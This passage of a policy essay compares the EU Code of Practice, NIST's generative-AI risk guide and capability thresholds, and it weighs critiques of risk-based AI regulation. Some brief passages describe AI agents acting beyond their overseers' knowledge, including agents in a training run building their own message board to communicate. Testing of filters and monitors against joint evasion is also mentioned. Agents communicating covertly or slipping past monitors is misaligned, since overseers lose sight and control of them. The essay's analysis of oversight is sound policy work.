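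Signatories must report serious incidents quickly. For a serious cybersecurity breach, they have five days from learning that their model was involved. The reports must describe the chain of events and any related pattern of near misses. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that in November Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the Commission had received incident reports but still had no overall picture. It had learned of some incidents from the press, and she said the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. The Commission therefore asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

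Her complaint is about interaction as well as missing paperwork. If two companies each report a faulty test environment, neither has to mention that the same contractor built both. Someone at the AI Office has to compare the reports, and Lawfare cites a study in which the group Pour Demain found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

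### NIST's wider list

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology takes a broader view in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), also known as AI 600-1, a guide for organisations that develop or use generative AI. It covers risks in a model, in a system, in a particular use, and in the wider "ecosystem" beyond any one organisation. One ecosystem risk is an "algorithmic monoculture", in which many organisations rely on the same model and so become more likely to fail together, as with the hundred hospitals whose agents make similar errors.

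Two of NIST's twelve categories also concern interaction. "Human-AI configuration" includes people relying too much on a system, and "value chain and component integration" includes untraceable parts from outside suppliers. In one NIST example, similar to the invented hospital, a false summary of patient information leads doctors to the wrong diagnosis or treatment.

NIST's guide covers only risks for which there was already evidence in 2024, and leaves out speculative risks from more advanced systems. This keeps the list credible, but new kinds of interaction will be missing until they have caused trouble. The guide is also voluntary.

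| Question | Code of Practice | NIST's guide |
|---|---|---|
| What do assessors examine? | A model, with its foreseeable uses and surroundings | A model, system, use or ecosystem |
| Must they consider interactions? | Yes, when identifying risks | No, but several categories describe them |
| Who decides what is acceptable? | The developer, using criteria it has to justify | Each organisation, according to its own tolerance for risk |
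| What leads to a new assessment? | Material changes, incidents, near misses and fixed dates | The organisation decides |

### From a test score to a decision

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework already included capability thresholds when the Commission published the Code. OpenAI, for example, requires safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, and also during development for models with "Critical" capability. METR (2025) has published a template for such frameworks, based mainly on the Code and partly on what companies' existing policies have in common.

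For example, a developer setting a threshold under the Code might decide that a model reaches a new tier for cyber offence if it can break into 50 of 100 test networks without human help. The developer would explain this choice in its framework, along with the safeguards needed at that tier.

1. Partway through training, a quick automated test gives a score of 20, so the developer plans a fuller one.
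2. Before release, testers give the model software tools and try to bring out its best performance. It breaks into 44 networks. With only 100 networks, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 34 to 54, so the true rate could be above 50 per cent.
3. The Code requires a safety margin. The developer has set it at 10 networks, so any score of 40 or more counts as reaching the tier.
4. The developer limits access to approved customers and adds a filter that blocks requests for help with attacks. In a repeat test, the model breaks into 3 networks.
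5. The developer judges the remaining risk acceptable and releases the model. It sends the AI Office its reasons and the conditions under which they would no longer hold.

The process works well for the risk it was designed for. The developer had to act on a score below 50, and an outsider could check whether the developer followed its own rule. But a score of 3 doesn't show whether every network is slightly vulnerable or a few are badly protected. If every network has a 3 per cent chance of being broken into on each independent attempt, 100 attempts would get into any given network about 95 per cent of the time. If three networks are badly protected and the other 97 are secure, 100 attempts on each would still get into only three. Testers could distinguish these cases by repeating the attempts. They would also have to let agents share what they learn, since agents that do so may get into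 networks that no single agent could.

| Interaction | Could this threshold catch it? |
|---|---|
| The model does more damage with software tools | Yes, if testers provide the tools |
| Many agents share what they have learned | Only if testers let several agents communicate |
| The filter and the monitoring software miss the same attack | Only if testers try to get past both together |
| Clinicians read less carefully after a machine has checked a draft | No, because this requires no dangerous capability |
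| Agents at a hundred hospitals make the same mistake | No, because each agent could pass the test by itself |

Developers know that tests of a single model are incomplete. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) note that Microsoft and Google DeepMind both acknowledge that harm comes from AI's interaction with people, society and the environment. Gandhi and colleagues also argue that capability tests before release, though central to companies' safety frameworks, have limited power to predict risk. Carlucci and colleagues found that several safety tasks in such documents had no named owner.

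### The case against regulating by risk

*Regulating the Risks of AI* (Kaminski, 2023) argues that treating AI's harms as "risks" is itself a policy choice. Risk regulation usually assumes that people will adopt a technology, and then tries to fix it. It works best on harms that are easy to count. In the hospital, an assessor could count wrong drugs but might leave out what is lost when family doctors stop ringing the ward. Risk regulation can also make a political decision look like a technical one, and it does not usually compensate people who have been harmed.

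Kaminski distinguishes at least four models of risk regulation:

- numerical risk assessment, which American agencies developed from the 1960s to the 1980s
- democratic oversight, as in American environmental law
- a British model in which regulators concentrate their efforts on the biggest risks
- an organisation's management of its own risks, as in NIST's standards

The Code mostly resembles the last of these, with a regulator who can check the results. The developer still decides how much risk is acceptable.

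A British case shows how a list of risks can depend on who writes it. During the Covid-19 pandemic, officials used an algorithm to help set school exam grades, and 40 per cent of students got lower marks than they could reasonably have expected. Teachers had worried about the lasting effects of marks that were too low, and the designers about marks that were too high. Kondor and colleagues (2024) use this case to argue for studying AI as part of a complex system. Fariba Karimi, one of the researchers, says in Complexity Science Hub's *Experts Urge Complex Systems Approach to Assess AI Risks* that long-term risks are not "the linear combination of short-term risks" and can grow exponentially.

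Their own simulation models a social network of 2,000 people, 30 per cent of them from a minority. At each step, it replaces a few links with new ones that are more likely to lead to people who already rank highly. After 60 rounds, the minority's share of the top tenth has fallen from 23.4 to 21.8 per cent. This shows how feedback can make an inequality worse without any single bad decision, but the change is small and shows no sign of exponential growth.

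*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) makes the broader criticism that risk-based rules assume that people can list harms in advance, that causes stay stable, and that the rules do not change the system they regulate. But companies adapt to rules. They might split a high-risk product into parts that each fall below the legal threshold, or pass the risk on to their customers. Compliance could then improve while the harm moved elsewhere. Paz wants regulators to map how the people and organisations involved affect one another, simulate a rule before adopting it, and revise it as they learn.

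This argument is plausible but largely theoretical, and it does not show how often AI companies displace harm this way. It also fits fixed categories of AI system better than the Code, under which changes in use and near misses can lead to a new assessment. Paz thinks better risk models cannot solve the problem, because risk arises from a changing system. That claim is too strong in the hospital's case, since the hospital learned a lot about its changing system by planting errors.

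An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University, argues that total harm may not fall when each company reduces the hazard in its own component. After a levee failed during Hurricane Katrina, the authorities built a flood control system for $14.5 billion, but weak public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths. The essay recommends starting from the harm and working back to everything that contributes to it, much as an STPA analyst starts from losses.

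### Why thresholds are easier to enforce

Supporters of thresholds can answer that a regulator must be able to tell when someone has broken a rule. Under the Code, tiers must be measurable, and a developer must justify them in a framework that it confirms at least two weeks before releasing a model. This makes it harder to relax a tier quietly after a bad result and lets an auditor compare the score, the rule and the decision.

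Specific harms are even easier to ban, because victims can complain about them without a theory of complex systems. On 2 December 2026 an EU ban took effect on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

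By comparison, it would be hard to decide whom to fine under a rule that hospitals' agents must not spread errors faster than staff can correct them. If ten agents already read every output and an eleventh makes the errors multiply, the hospital that added the eleventh did nothing different from the other ten hospitals. The developer did not know about the connection, and each agent worked as well as before.

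This is a good reason to keep thresholds, but not to limit assessment to them. Lawmakers could divide a duty to assess the whole system into smaller duties. For example, they could require whoever connects a new agent to test how many planted errors it spreads, and whoever runs the shared records to add up the results. The Knight essay similarly proposes that organisations that deploy AI assess their own uses instead of systemic risks. That would suit the hospital, but a regulator or another outside body would have to assess the errors that hospitals share.

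### Assessing more than the model

Gandhi and colleagues propose assessing a whole society, usually a country. They use indicators of three things:

- **Vulnerability** covers conditions that make harm more likely, such as heavy reliance on digital services.
- **Coping capacity** covers the means to respond straight away, such as emergency services and stocks of medicine.
- **Adaptive capacity** covers longer-term preparation, such as training more cybersecurity specialists.

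Gandhi and colleagues tried the method on Australia for cyberattacks and for chemical or biological attacks. They identified possible improvements, such as larger medical stockpiles. They did not calculate an overall score, and they could not tell whether Australia was resilient enough because they had no agreed standard or comparable results from other countries.

This kind of assessment could reveal that a country has too few doctors who can still write discharge summaries during an outage, but it would not show how agents affect one another. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to observe how the indicators depend on each other, and that their assessment describes a changing society at a single point in time. National averages can also hide shortages. A country might have enough cybersecurity specialists overall but hardly any in its hospitals.

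Another proposal is for AI companies to make safety cases before frontier training runs continue, which OpenAI called for in September 2026. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. The Knight essay objects that such cases often try to show only that a model cannot cause large-scale harm. A safety case for a training run could cover more. In one, OpenAI would have had to argue that its agents could not communicate or reach the internet, and its staff could have tested both claims. However, a reviewer would still have had to anticipate that the agents might build their own message board.

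Outside evaluators embedded in a company could learn things that a written case leaves out. The Code already gives some independent evaluators access to a model's written reasoning and to a version with few safeguards, but this access covers only the model. Embedded evaluators could also watch how staff handled alerts, and might have questioned the decision to continue after the staff found the message board in June. They would not see errors the company shares with others unless they could share findings with evaluators at other companies. If every company used the same evaluators, those evaluators' blind spots would become a common cause of failure.

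An Illinois law addresses audits, which would show more about drift. An auditor who checks a company against its own framework can find out whether staff still review alerts as quickly as the framework requires and whether exceptions have piled up. But if the framework does not mention agents communicating, the company could pass the audit while its agents were doing so. An auditor would be more likely to notice this if the law also required checking incident records for events the framework did not anticipate.
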